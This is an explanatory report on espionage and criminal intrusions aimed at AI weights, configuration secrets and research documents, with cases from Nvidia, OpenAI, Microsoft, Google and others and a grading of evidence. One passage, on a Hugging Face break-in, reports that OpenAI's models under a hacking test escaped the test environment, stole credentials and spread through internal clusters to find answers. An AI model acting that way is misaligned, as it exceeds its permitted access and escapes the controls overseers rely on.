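# State-affiliated and criminal intrusions that target AI model weights, AI configuration files and AI-related documents

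## What attackers can take from an AI developer or user, and how a theft becomes known

An intruder who breaks into an organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence may want to copy the trained model, the files that set how it runs and what it connects to, and the notes, code, messages and contracts of the people who work on it. Government spies and criminal extortionists both break into networks for such material. Their targets extend well beyond AI laboratories, and in recent years have included medical and military research institutions, drug companies and media firms.

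What an organisation can lose depends on how it uses AI. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, sorts organisations into consumers, which use other companies' language models as supplied; integrators, which connect such models to their own data and tools; and trainers, which train models themselves. Most of the organisations Mandiant sees are consumers or integrators. The leaders of one client had told their security team to guard against model theft, although the client had no model to steal because its application only sent requests to an outside provider's model. In its assessments, Mandiant found more basic weaknesses, such as chatbot conversations that developers had left in users' browser histories.

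### Model weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, stored as ordinary files. Anyone with these files, the code that runs them and a suitable machine can run the model. A developer usually keeps the weights on the storage that serves the training machines and on the servers that answer users' requests. Companies with closed models do not release the files. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as explaining that it gives outsiders access through an API, a channel for requests and answers, to keep control of the weights and source code. Developers of open-weight models publish the files, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them.

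*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that anyone who has a frontier model's weight file can run and adapt the model without doing any research of their own. Further training can also remove the refusals that the developer built in, and a skilled reader of the weights may learn some of the techniques used to produce them. However, a thief needs expensive hardware to run a large model, and the files are big enough that copying them out takes time.

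The developer cannot undo any of this. It can fix the security flaw, retire the model and train a better one, which will leave the stolen copy outdated, but that copy will keep working for whoever has it.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. News reports often mention it alongside intrusions, but it requires only a large number of prompts, not a break-in. Google counted more than 100 million prompts in one such campaign against its own models, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese trade-press account of Google's findings.

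### AI configuration files

A configuration file is usually a short text file that sets how software behaves. In AI work, some of these files fix the settings for a training run. Others specify which version of a model a server should load and where it should send each request. Still others connect a model to outside tools and data, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for this. Developers keep these files on their own computers, in code repositories and on the machines that run the finished product.

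Many of these files contain secrets, such as the passwords, tokens and API keys that let a person or a program into a system. A program needs a secret to call a paid model or a customer database, and developers often write it into the configuration. The files may also contain prompts, the standing instructions that a company writes for its model.

Most thieves are mainly after secrets, such as access keys. With a stolen key they can run language models at the victim's expense or sell that access, a practice called LLMjacking. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, Google's analysts have reported thefts of access to both paid AI services and cloud computing. A key may also give access to something more valuable than a model. Mandiant's testers exploited a flaw in a tool used by a client's chatbot and recovered the key an AI agent used to search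 the client's sensitive service tickets. Thieves also collect secrets in bulk, and the files of AI coding assistants are now among the places they search. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google found one server whose operators were sorting and checking more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

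Prompts and routing settings are usually worth less to an attacker, since they mainly show a competitor how a product works. But if a company's product is largely good prompts on top of someone else's model, they may be most of what the company owns.

A key is the only stolen item that the victim can make worthless. When an administrator revokes it and issues a new one, the thief's copy stops working. This helps only if somebody notices the theft and finds every exposed key, and it does not recover what the thief took while the key worked. The company can also rewrite its prompts, but the thief still has the old ones.

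### AI-related documents

The category of AI-related documents is the most loosely defined and includes research notes, designs, source code, plans, internal messages and contracts. These are kept in email, chat, shared drives and repositories, and on laptops.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND concentrate on the most valuable know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. These are the techniques and knowledge that make AI systems materially better. A thief may be able to get the same training recipe by copying code, stealing an internal document or getting one of the people who devised it to talk. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences, and the researchers saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's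 language models, which is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

Stolen know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They argue that a rival who had obtained the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, but could have made each of its later language models far more usable. They add that such know-how is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

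The comparison is also an argument about what a theft could do, not a finding that stolen documents have sped up a rival's work. The group drew on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts and a targeted literature search, and did not try to measure the damage from any particular theft.

Most AI-related documents contain no technical insight. A contract or a memo on export controls reveals an organisation's intentions, which may interest a foreign ministry more than an engineer. The term "AI-related documents" in a theft report can therefore cover anything from a training method to a meeting invitation.

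A victim cannot take back a stolen document or weight file, but the harm from a stolen document fades over time. Some technical advantages last weeks and others last years, until someone else finds the same method or a better one replaces it. A company whose plan was stolen can sometimes change it.

### Who breaks in

A state-affiliated group is one that analysts link to a government, whether its members are staff, contractors or allies. Such groups mostly want information and continued access, so they have good reason to stay hidden, because a victim who discovers them will try to shut them out. One example is UNC6508, which Google links to China. (Google gives UNC numbers to clusters of intrusions that its analysts have not yet merged into a named group.) According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers went undetected in North American research institutions for a year* (2026), UNC6508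 remained in its victims' systems for more than a year before anyone noticed.

Criminal groups work for money, through extortion, resale or fraud. They steal keys to sell them. Infosecurity Magazine describes a group, labelled UNC6780, that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Criminals also steal models and research for data-theft extortion, in which they copy a company's files and demand payment for not publishing them. In the second quarter of 2026, Google recorded several such operations in which the files included models, prompts, source code and AI research. A gang can do this without understanding the model or owning a machine that could run it, as long as the victim fears publication.

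State-affiliated and criminal attackers overlap in what they take and sometimes in how they use it. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that China-linked groups have run AI inside cloud systems they had broken into, using the victims' computing power and facing less outside monitoring. This resembles LLMjacking, with the added benefit of concealment. Stolen material might also pass between the two kinds of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who cannot use an insight could sell it to someone who can, but they cite no case of this.

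RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, groups attackers by what they are able to do, because motive is a poor guide to skill. Its scale runs from opportunistic, financially driven criminals to highly resourced state operations, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

### How an intrusion runs

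Intrusions tend to go through the same stages, whoever is behind them. To get in first, attackers may trick an employee into entering a password on a fake login page, exploit an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing server, or buy a stolen password. They may also tamper with software that the victim trusts and will install, which is called a supply-chain compromise. Investigators often cannot tell which method the attackers used. Google never established how UNC6508 first got into its victims' servers, although it saw the group probing old, vulnerable versions of REDCap, a program that medical researchers use for surveys and databases.

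The first machine attackers reach seldom holds what they want, so they search it for secrets such as passwords and tokens, use these to enter other machines, and search again. UNC6508 collected usernames and passwords from the login pages of the research software and eventually used what it had gathered to get into an administrator's account. Malware can do some of this searching automatically. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has described a program that steals developers' tokens and then uses the AI tools already on the victim's computer to search for more.

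Once attackers have enough access, they search for the material, collect it in one place and move it out of the network. This last step, called exfiltration, turns an intrusion into a theft. Attackers can also combine these steps. UNC6508, for example, set up a rule that made the victim's own mail system forward any message containing one of nearly 150 terms to a Gmail account.

The pace varies widely. UNC6508's mail rule came more than a year after its first break-in. Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal group that planned, built and carried out a mass credential harvest within six hours of compromising an organisation's cloud systems.

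### How anyone finds out, and how sure they can be

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim has to learn of the theft in some other way. The victim may notice odd activity in its own logs. A security company may recognise the same malware in several networks and warn their owners, as Google did with UNC6508's victims in the United States and Canada. Thieves who want to extort the victim may announce the theft themselves, because extortion cannot work otherwise. Since gangs choose when to reveal extortion, while espionage is discovered late or never, a count of known cases is bad evidence for which kind of attacker takes more.

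The evidence in any one case falls into one of five grades.

The weakest evidence is a security vendor's inference about motive. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes Chinese targeting of AI research as "likely designed" to help Chinese developers build models. This may well be right, but such judgements change from one report to another. In June 2026 The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, a Reuters report, listed AI as one of UNC6508's interests, alongside military strategy, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare and medicine. By September, Infosecurity Magazine was describing the same campaign as specifically targeting proprietary AI research.

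*Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a China-linked group wrote to AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms, posing as a former White House official and inviting them to join an invented advisory committee. Those who replied received a link to a fake login page, which is good evidence that the group wanted passwords but does not show that anyone entered one.

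Access means that the intruders reached a system or account where the material was. They could have read or copied it, and investigators with incomplete logs may never learn whether they did. Confirmed exfiltration means that someone has established that the data left, because investigators found a record of the transfer or a copy on the attackers' server, or because the thieves produced files that the victim recognises. ITmedia's account of an extortion case at a health-care organisation belongs in this grade, since it lists AI research data and a proprietary model among the things stolen. The last grade is publication or sale, when other people have the material and outsiders can examine it. A threat to publish does not meet this standard, nor does a gang's own description of what it stole, which is promotional.

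Much reporting blurs these grades by using the word "targeted", which can mean anything from a speculative e-mail to a stolen model. It also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because Ticong, Mitchell, ITmedia and Infosecurity Magazine's September article all draw on the same document, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September. The four articles therefore count as a single source, and since Google rarely names the victims, outsiders have little to check it against.

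### Attribution

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion, and careful analysts state their confidence in it. They compare the malware, servers and working habits with those of earlier cases and consider who would want what the intruders looked for. A Google analyst told Reuters that UNC6508's methods were broadly consistent with many years of China-linked hacking aimed at information of interest to the Chinese government. Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning illicit hacking.

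Both kinds of clue have weaknesses. Attackers can use each other's tools. UNC6780's malware, for example, is now openly available, and Google expects others to copy the group's tactics. Reasoning from an attacker's apparent interests can be circular. If analysts attribute an intrusion to China partly because the search terms suit Chinese interests, the attribution is not independent evidence of what China is seeking.

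Even detailed technical evidence may not identify an attacker. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, reported a break-in by an unknown attacker in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. Its staff could tell from a log of more than 17,000 events that autonomous AI agents had stolen credentials, spread through several internal clusters over a weekend and reached some internal datasets. They could not tell which model drove the agents. This evidence would have fit espionage and extortion equally well. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, as ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, and they had escaped the test environment to look for the answers.

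## The first known cases, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, outsiders stole files from Nvidia, messages from OpenAI and mail from Microsoft, and someone sent malware to a handful of AI specialists in the United States. During part of the same period, a Google engineer copied his employer's designs for AI supercomputers without breaking in. The evidence is very uneven. A jury examined what the engineer took, but almost everything publicly known about the OpenAI theft comes from two anonymous people.

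### Lapsus$ and Nvidia, 2022

In February 2022 a gang called Lapsus$ broke into the network of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use to train their models. The gang copied files and demanded money in exchange for not publishing them. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US government panel that examined major hacking incidents, described Lapsus$ as loosely organised and said some of its members were juveniles. The board was struck by how easily the gang got into well-defended organisations.

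Lapsus$ relied heavily on manipulating people. At the London trial of two alleged members, jurors saw group chats in which the gang told someone it had hired to call Nvidia's staff help desk, pose as an employee and try to get login details, according to *The 17-year-old Albanian wants 4 million USD*, an account of the case on the website of Western Balkans University in Albania. The chats are good evidence of what the gang tried, but they do not establish that the call got it into Nvidia. In other break-ins, the gang repeatedly sent employees late-night requests to approve a login until someone did.

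Nvidia learned of the intrusion on 23 February 2022 and soon confirmed that the thieves had employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to leak it, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* (2022). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online* reported that the leak included the source code of DLSS, a graphics feature that uses a neural network to turn low-resolution game images into sharper ones. Customers already had the finished program, but Nvidia had kept the source code private.

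The stolen credentials included more than 70,000 employee email addresses with password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords, according to *NVIDIA Data Breach*, an entry on the breach-checking website Have I Been Pwned. Other hackers unscrambled many of the passwords and shared them. Nvidia had told Tom's Hardware that it employed more than 20,000 people, so the list probably included former staff and people with several accounts. Lapsus$ also took two code-signing certificates, which a company uses to show that a program is its own. Anyone holding a stolen certificate can try to pass off malware as the company's software.

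Nvidia confirmed the theft and outsiders could inspect the files, so this case belongs in the strongest grade of evidence, publication. The gang's own claims are less reliable. It said it had spent about a week in Nvidia's systems and accused Nvidia of hacking back and infecting its machines with ransomware. HotHardware could not establish what was behind that accusation. TechTarget called Lapsus$ a ransomware group, but Nvidia found no sign that anyone had deployed ransomware on its network. The gang seems to have used stolen data for extortion without encrypting anything.

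Lapsus$ seems to have taken whatever looked valuable at Nvidia, so it would be a stretch to call this an attack on AI. The DLSS code does concern AI work, but the gang boasted of schematics, drivers and firmware. By the time of the trial in 2023, reporters were introducing Nvidia as the company that makes chips for AI chatbots, but the break-in happened nine months before ChatGPT was released.

British police first arrested the two suspects, Arion Kurtaj and a younger boy, on 22 January 2022, before the Nvidia break-in. They released both while the investigation continued, then arrested them again on 31 March. In August 2023 a jury convicted the younger defendant, by then 17, over attempts to blackmail Nvidia and the telecommunications company BT, according to The Record's *British court convicts two teen Lapsus$ members of hacking tech firms*. Despite that headline, the court did not convict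 Kurtaj. Psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, and found that he had, according to LBC's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree* (2023). The jury's findings make the attribution to Lapsus$ firm. After two years of treatment in a secure hospital, Kurtaj is now fit to plead, and his trial is due to begin on 9 November 2026, according to Red Lion Chambers' *RLC instructed to defend in major cybercrime case* (2026), a notice from his barristers.

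### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The New York Times first reported the intrusion in July 2024, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Times did not report how the hacker got in.

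It also did not report which discussions the hacker copied, so the value of the theft is hard to judge. The two sources described the stolen material as details about the design of OpenAI's technologies, which could include very valuable information or very little of value. RAND's researchers found that some valuable techniques fit into a few sentences, and engineers explaining their work to one another on a forum are likely to write such sentences. They also write about failed experiments, abandoned plans and matters unrelated to work.

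OpenAI's executives told employees about the theft at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board of directors. They did not announce it publicly or report it to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the theft a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link between him and a foreign government.

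Both reasons are open to question. A company that discloses only thefts of other people's data will stay silent when it loses its own research, which is what a rival or a foreign government would want from OpenAI. OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but it gave no public evidence, and by not involving the FBI it missed a chance to have someone else test that belief. A private individual can also sell what he steals, so identifying the hacker would not have shown OpenAI where the information ended up.

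The Times also described a dispute inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said colleagues and a few leaders had mostly called the memo helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent it to some board members. He said this angered the company's leadership and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He also said a member of that department told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

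OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He replied that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had stripped of sensitive details and shown to three outside researchers for comment, as people at OpenAI often did. He also said OpenAI had told him that he would only have received a warning if not for the earlier trouble over the memo. OpenAI did not respond to the newsletter Transformer's request for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois later told the Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal and that the company disputed his description of its security. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, but neither side disputes that he had raised the concerns.

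The forum breach appears to have happened too early to be the incident that sent Aschenbrenner to the board, although the Times wrote that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast. Bourgeois stated that OpenAI had dealt with the breach, and told its board, before Aschenbrenner joined the company. (The version in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) omits that part of her reply.) Aschenbrenner placed the major incident a few weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee. A footnote to Patel's transcript also withdraws an earlier link, on the ground that the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI had a second serious security incident after the forum breach, and Aschenbrenner did not tell Patel what it was.

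People in the industry disagreed about how much a theft of this kind mattered. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else owned it. She said it might speed up something for a bad actor later on, and called the question "really speculative". The models she was discussing were far weaker than today's. By then OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency.

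### Microsoft's corporate mail, 2023 to 2024

The intruders who read Microsoft's email belonged to Midnight Blizzard, also known as Nobelium, which Microsoft identifies as a Russian state-sponsored group. In late November 2023 they began password spraying, or trying a few likely passwords against many accounts. They got into an old test account that was unconnected to Microsoft's live products but still had permissions that allowed access to corporate email. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began (Microsoft, 2024).

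The group used those permissions to open what Microsoft called a very small percentage of its corporate mailboxes, which belonged to senior leaders and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. It copied some messages and attached documents. Microsoft's investigators concluded that the group was at first looking for information about itself. Microsoft's security staff track Midnight Blizzard, so their mail would show the group how much they knew about it.

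As far as anyone has established, AI was not the group's aim. Microsoft develops AI and is a partner of OpenAI, so its leaders' mail may well have contained AI plans or contract terms, but the company has not described the stolen documents in enough detail to tell. The intrusion is relevant here mainly because it shows how much a thief can do with ordinary correspondence.

In January 2024 Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had reached customers' systems, production systems, source code or AI systems. In March it reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to break in further, and had got into some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying to use secrets that customers and Microsoft had emailed each other. It had stepped up some parts of the attack, including password spraying, which increased tenfold from January to February.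 Microsoft still saw no sign that the group had compromised Microsoft-hosted customer systems. The March update did not mention AI systems. Since the finding about source code lasted less than two months, it would be unwise to treat the January finding about AI systems as final.

The damage spread to Microsoft's correspondents. On 11 April CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *ED 24-02*, a directive to federal agencies whose correspondence with Microsoft the group had stolen. The agencies had to review the stolen messages, reset the credentials these exposed, and secure their most powerful accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In the directive, CISA called the theft "a grave and unacceptable risk to agencies". An AI company's email poses the same problem because it contains the secrets of suppliers and customers as well as the company's own, and a group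 that came for one kind of information can use what it finds to go after another.

### SugarGh0st and SweetSpecter, 2024

In May 2024, by contrast, an attacker targeted AI specialists in particular. The security company Proofpoint found that the attacker had emailed malware to people at US organisations involved in AI, in universities, private industry and government. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* calls the sender UNK_SweetSpecter, a label similar to Google's UNC numbers. The malware was SugarGh0st RAT, a remote access trojan that lets its operator control an infected computer from a distance.

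The emails came from a free account, had an AI theme and invited the recipient to open an attached zip archive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SugarGh0st RAT Variant Used in Targeted AI Industry Attacks*. Opening the archive began the process that installed the malware. Proofpoint considered neither the malware nor the attack chain technically sophisticated, but its analysts were more impressed by the choice of recipients. The campaign appeared to target fewer than 10 people, all of whom seemed, from public information, to have a direct connection to a single leading American AI organisation.

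A list that short is strong evidence that someone found out who worked on what and chose these people deliberately. It is weaker evidence of what the sender hoped to find on their computers. Proofpoint inferred that the aim was probably to obtain non-public information about generative AI, according to a summary on a threat-intelligence site, SecuriTricks' *SugarGh0st RAT Used to Target American Artificial Intelligence Experts* (2024). One reason was that the emails followed recent reports of American efforts to limit China's access to the technology. The inference is plausible, but Proofpoint had seen the group's emails and not its instructions, and the timing would fit almost any Chinese interest in an AI company that spring.

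The link to China is also weaker than press coverage suggested. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0stRAT, an older, widely available trojan typically used by Chinese-speaking hackers. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, first described SugarGh0st in November 2023 and thought that its operators worked in Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of language in the group's earlier campaigns, but had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution and could not tie the emails with high confidence to a particular state objective. The language traces narrow the list of suspects, but Chinese-speaking criminals and spies would both leave them. Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024) nevertheless opened with "a likely Chinese threat actor".

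The malware's other uses do not identify the attackers either, because a tool is weaker evidence of who is responsible when more groups use it. Earlier attackers had aimed SugarGh0st mostly at people in Central and East Asia. Talos found it behind decoys that imitated government papers, conference invitations and a research abstract, and took Proofpoint's discovery as a sign that hackers were adopting it against a wider range of targets.

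Proofpoint did not name the AI organisation. Wikipedia's *SugarGh0st RAT* lists OpenAI employees among the targets, which would fit a campaign against one leading American developer, but an encyclopedia entry is weak evidence for the identification. Proofpoint's findings concern emails that someone sent, and are not evidence that the sender obtained any AI research. The campaign therefore belongs in the same grade as the fake advisory committee of July 2026, as an attempted intrusion.

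### Linwei Ding, an insider at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, an insider, produced a more detailed public list of stolen AI documents than any of these intrusions. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal account on Google's cloud service. In December 2023 he downloaded them to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* attributes these facts to the trial evidence.

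The pages were about the machinery for training and running large models. They covered the following:

- the architecture and workings of Google's Tensor Processing Units, the chips it designs for AI, and of the systems built around them
- Google's systems based on graphics processors, the more common type of AI chip
- the software through which the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer
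- the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed to move data quickly within its AI supercomputers and its cloud

The Justice Department's description of Ding's documents does not include model weights. In one respect, the documents may have been more useful to a new company than weights would have been. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that know-how is of little use without computing power, and Ding's documents were about how to build that computing power. The designs would still have to be turned into a working machine, and prosecutors did not claim that anyone had done this.

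Ding's own plans explain why he wanted these particular pages. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, while still employed by Google, he was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of China's schemes to attract skilled people, and promised to help the country reach international standards in computing infrastructure.

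A federal grand jury first indicted him in March 2024. A second indictment, in February 2025, described seven categories of trade secrets and charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on all fourteen counts. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, and each count of trade-secret theft up to 10. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

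The Justice Department described evidence that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government, by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom AI chips. That supports a conviction for economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, but it does not mean that an official recruited him or told him what to take. An FBI official went further and said that Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government". On the published facts he looks like an entrepreneur who hoped that the state would support his business, so a count of Chinese state intrusions should not include him.

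The case is well documented largely because he was an insider. Investigators had a named suspect, a cooperative employer and a personal account full of the employer's files, whereas Proofpoint had a few emails from a free address. Because his access was legitimate, defenses against outsiders alone would not have stopped him. American AI companies also cannot solve the problem by refusing to hire foreigners. The Times noted in its article on the forum breach that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality, and policy researchers warned that excluding foreign talent would significantly slow American AI. "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out," Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the paper.

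### No confirmed theft of weights

The thieves in these cases took source code, credentials, messages, mail and design documents. SweetSpecter's operators were probably after similar material. No one has confirmed a theft of model weights in any of these cases. When RAND published its study of how to protect weights in 2024, there was no confirmed public example of such a theft, and there was still none at the end of 2025.

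One likely reason these intruders did not take weights is that weights are harder to reach than documents and messages. People need documents and messages to do their jobs, so companies keep them in mailboxes, forums and shared folders that a single stolen password may open. Weights sit on training and serving systems that most employees never access, and the OpenAI hacker did not reach those systems. Timing probably mattered too, because when Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, few people outside the field would have known what a language model's weights were or how to sell them.

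The record also has gaps that would hide a theft of weights in particular. Lapsus$ announced its own crime because it wanted money. OpenAI kept the forum breach from the public for more than a year, reasoning that no customer or partner had lost any data. A quiet theft of weights would involve no customer data either, so a developer that discovered one could decide to tell nobody for the same reason.

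## Espionage against technology companies, 2025 to early 2026

During 2025, investigators found intruders who had been inside American organisations for more than a year on average, and linked them to China. Another China-linked group tried likely passwords against hundreds of organisations, while North Korean workers applied for jobs under false names. In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that China was stealing AI capabilities it could not build. However, the thefts that investigators have described from this period, which exclude any that went unnoticed, were mostly of email, source code, passwords and technical files.

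### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets intruders return to a system at will. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of break-ins at American organisations that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025. The victims included law firms, technology companies, online software providers and companies that run business processes for others. The intruders had gone undetected for an average of 393 days.

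They managed this mainly by hiding on network appliances, the dedicated devices that handle jobs such as remote access. The software that companies usually use to watch laptops and servers for suspicious behaviour does not run on many of these appliances, and companies often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. The group installed BRICKSTORM on them and probably used malware there to capture passwords. It then moved on to VMware vCenter, which administrators use to manage virtual machines, the software-based servers that do much of a company's computing.

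An intruder who controls vCenter can copy an entire server. In at least two cases the group cloned servers that stored passwords or managed logins, which would have let it read their files. It never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran, and it deleted them soon afterwards. Another victim had already begun investigating when the group, evidently following the investigation, planted a new copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal server and set it to stay silent until a date months away.

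Mandiant's investigators repeatedly found the group reading the email of particular developers, system administrators and people who worked on matters of economic or intelligence interest to China. In several cases the group also used valid credentials to log in to a victim's internal code store and download whole repositories. Yoder and colleagues suggested that source code could help the group find flaws that a software maker does not yet know about, and that access to a supplier could help it reach the supplier's customers.

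CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes similar intrusions, discovered in the summer of 2025, at American legal, technology and manufacturing companies. WARP PANDA, a China-linked group, had entered one of these networks in late 2023. It downloaded sensitive files about one victim's network engineering and incident response teams, which could have shown it how the company would look for an intruder. It also opened the mailboxes of employees who worked on subjects of interest to the Chinese government, and it probably used one victim's network to scout a government body in the Asia-Pacific region. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CrowdStrike believes the group's work helps China compete economically, advance its technology and extend its regional influence.

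The attribution to China is fairly strong, but the number of groups involved is less clear. Google attributes the intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related clusters with suspected links to China. Google does not treat UNC5221 as the same group as Silk Typhoon, though others have. CrowdStrike had seen only WARP PANDA use BRICKSTORM but acknowledged reports that several China-linked groups might have it. The two companies may have investigated some of the same break-ins, so adding their cases together could count some twice.

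Some of the technical clues are weak by themselves. The group mostly cloned servers between 01:00 and 10:00 Coordinated Universal Time, which is nine to six in Beijing, but also in Singapore and Perth. WARP PANDA's operators visited a Mandarin-language code repository. CISA's *Malware Analysis Report BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the US National Security Agency and Canada's cyber security centre, agrees with the companies and attributes the use of BRICKSTORM to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The agencies found the victims mainly in government services and information technology. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Warp Panda Targets North American Firms in Espionage Campaign*, they traced the hackers' access from at least April 2024 to at least 3 September 2025.

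### Why 90 days of logs are too few

Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If investigators arrive on day 393 of an intrusion, the logs go back only to about day 303 and omit the first ten months, when the intruders got in and perhaps took what they most wanted. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review of its investigations, that such policies leave organisations "completely blind" to the route of entry and the full scope of the intrusion.

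Longer retention would only partly solve this. Network appliances have little storage and may hold few traces. Intruders also remove evidence. WARP PANDA cleared logs and changed the dates on files, and in several of Mandiant's cases someone had removed BRICKSTORM before investigators arrived, so they found it only in old backups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) warns that these techniques make it nearly impossible to reconstruct when data left. A victim that cannot establish what it lost may have to assume the worst and issue a notice covering everything the intruders could have reached, which may overstate the theft.

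The 393-day figure applies to BRICKSTORM and is unusually high. The median dwell time was 122 days for all the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 14 days for intrusions of every kind. Even if an intrusion is found after 122 days, 90 days of logs don't cover the first month. These figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions, some of which may be even longer.

### MURKY PANDA's password spraying

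In a blog post about its study of attacks on technology companies, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that another China-linked group, MURKY PANDA, had sprayed passwords at more than 340 organisations. Most were American, and technology was among the most affected of the many sectors involved. In its 9 June press release, CrowdStrike (2026) said the campaign had "impacted" more than 340 entities, which makes it sound more successful than the blog post does.

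Most password-spraying attempts fail. CrowdStrike did not report in either announcement how many accounts were compromised or what, if anything, MURKY PANDA took, so the 340 organisations are best treated as targets rather than confirmed victims. Some may still have suffered serious losses, since a single account can be enough, as when Midnight Blizzard used a neglected test account to reach the email of Microsoft's leaders.

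Such a long list of targets is also poor evidence of what the group wanted, unlike the short list of people who received SugarGh0st. Trying the same few passwords at one more company takes little effort, so a group can spray hundreds of organisations first and decide afterwards which of the compromised accounts are worth reading.

### North Korean workers hired under false names

North Korean IT workers can get access to a company's systems by being hired and given an account. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Workers abroad used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies, including many in the Fortune 500.

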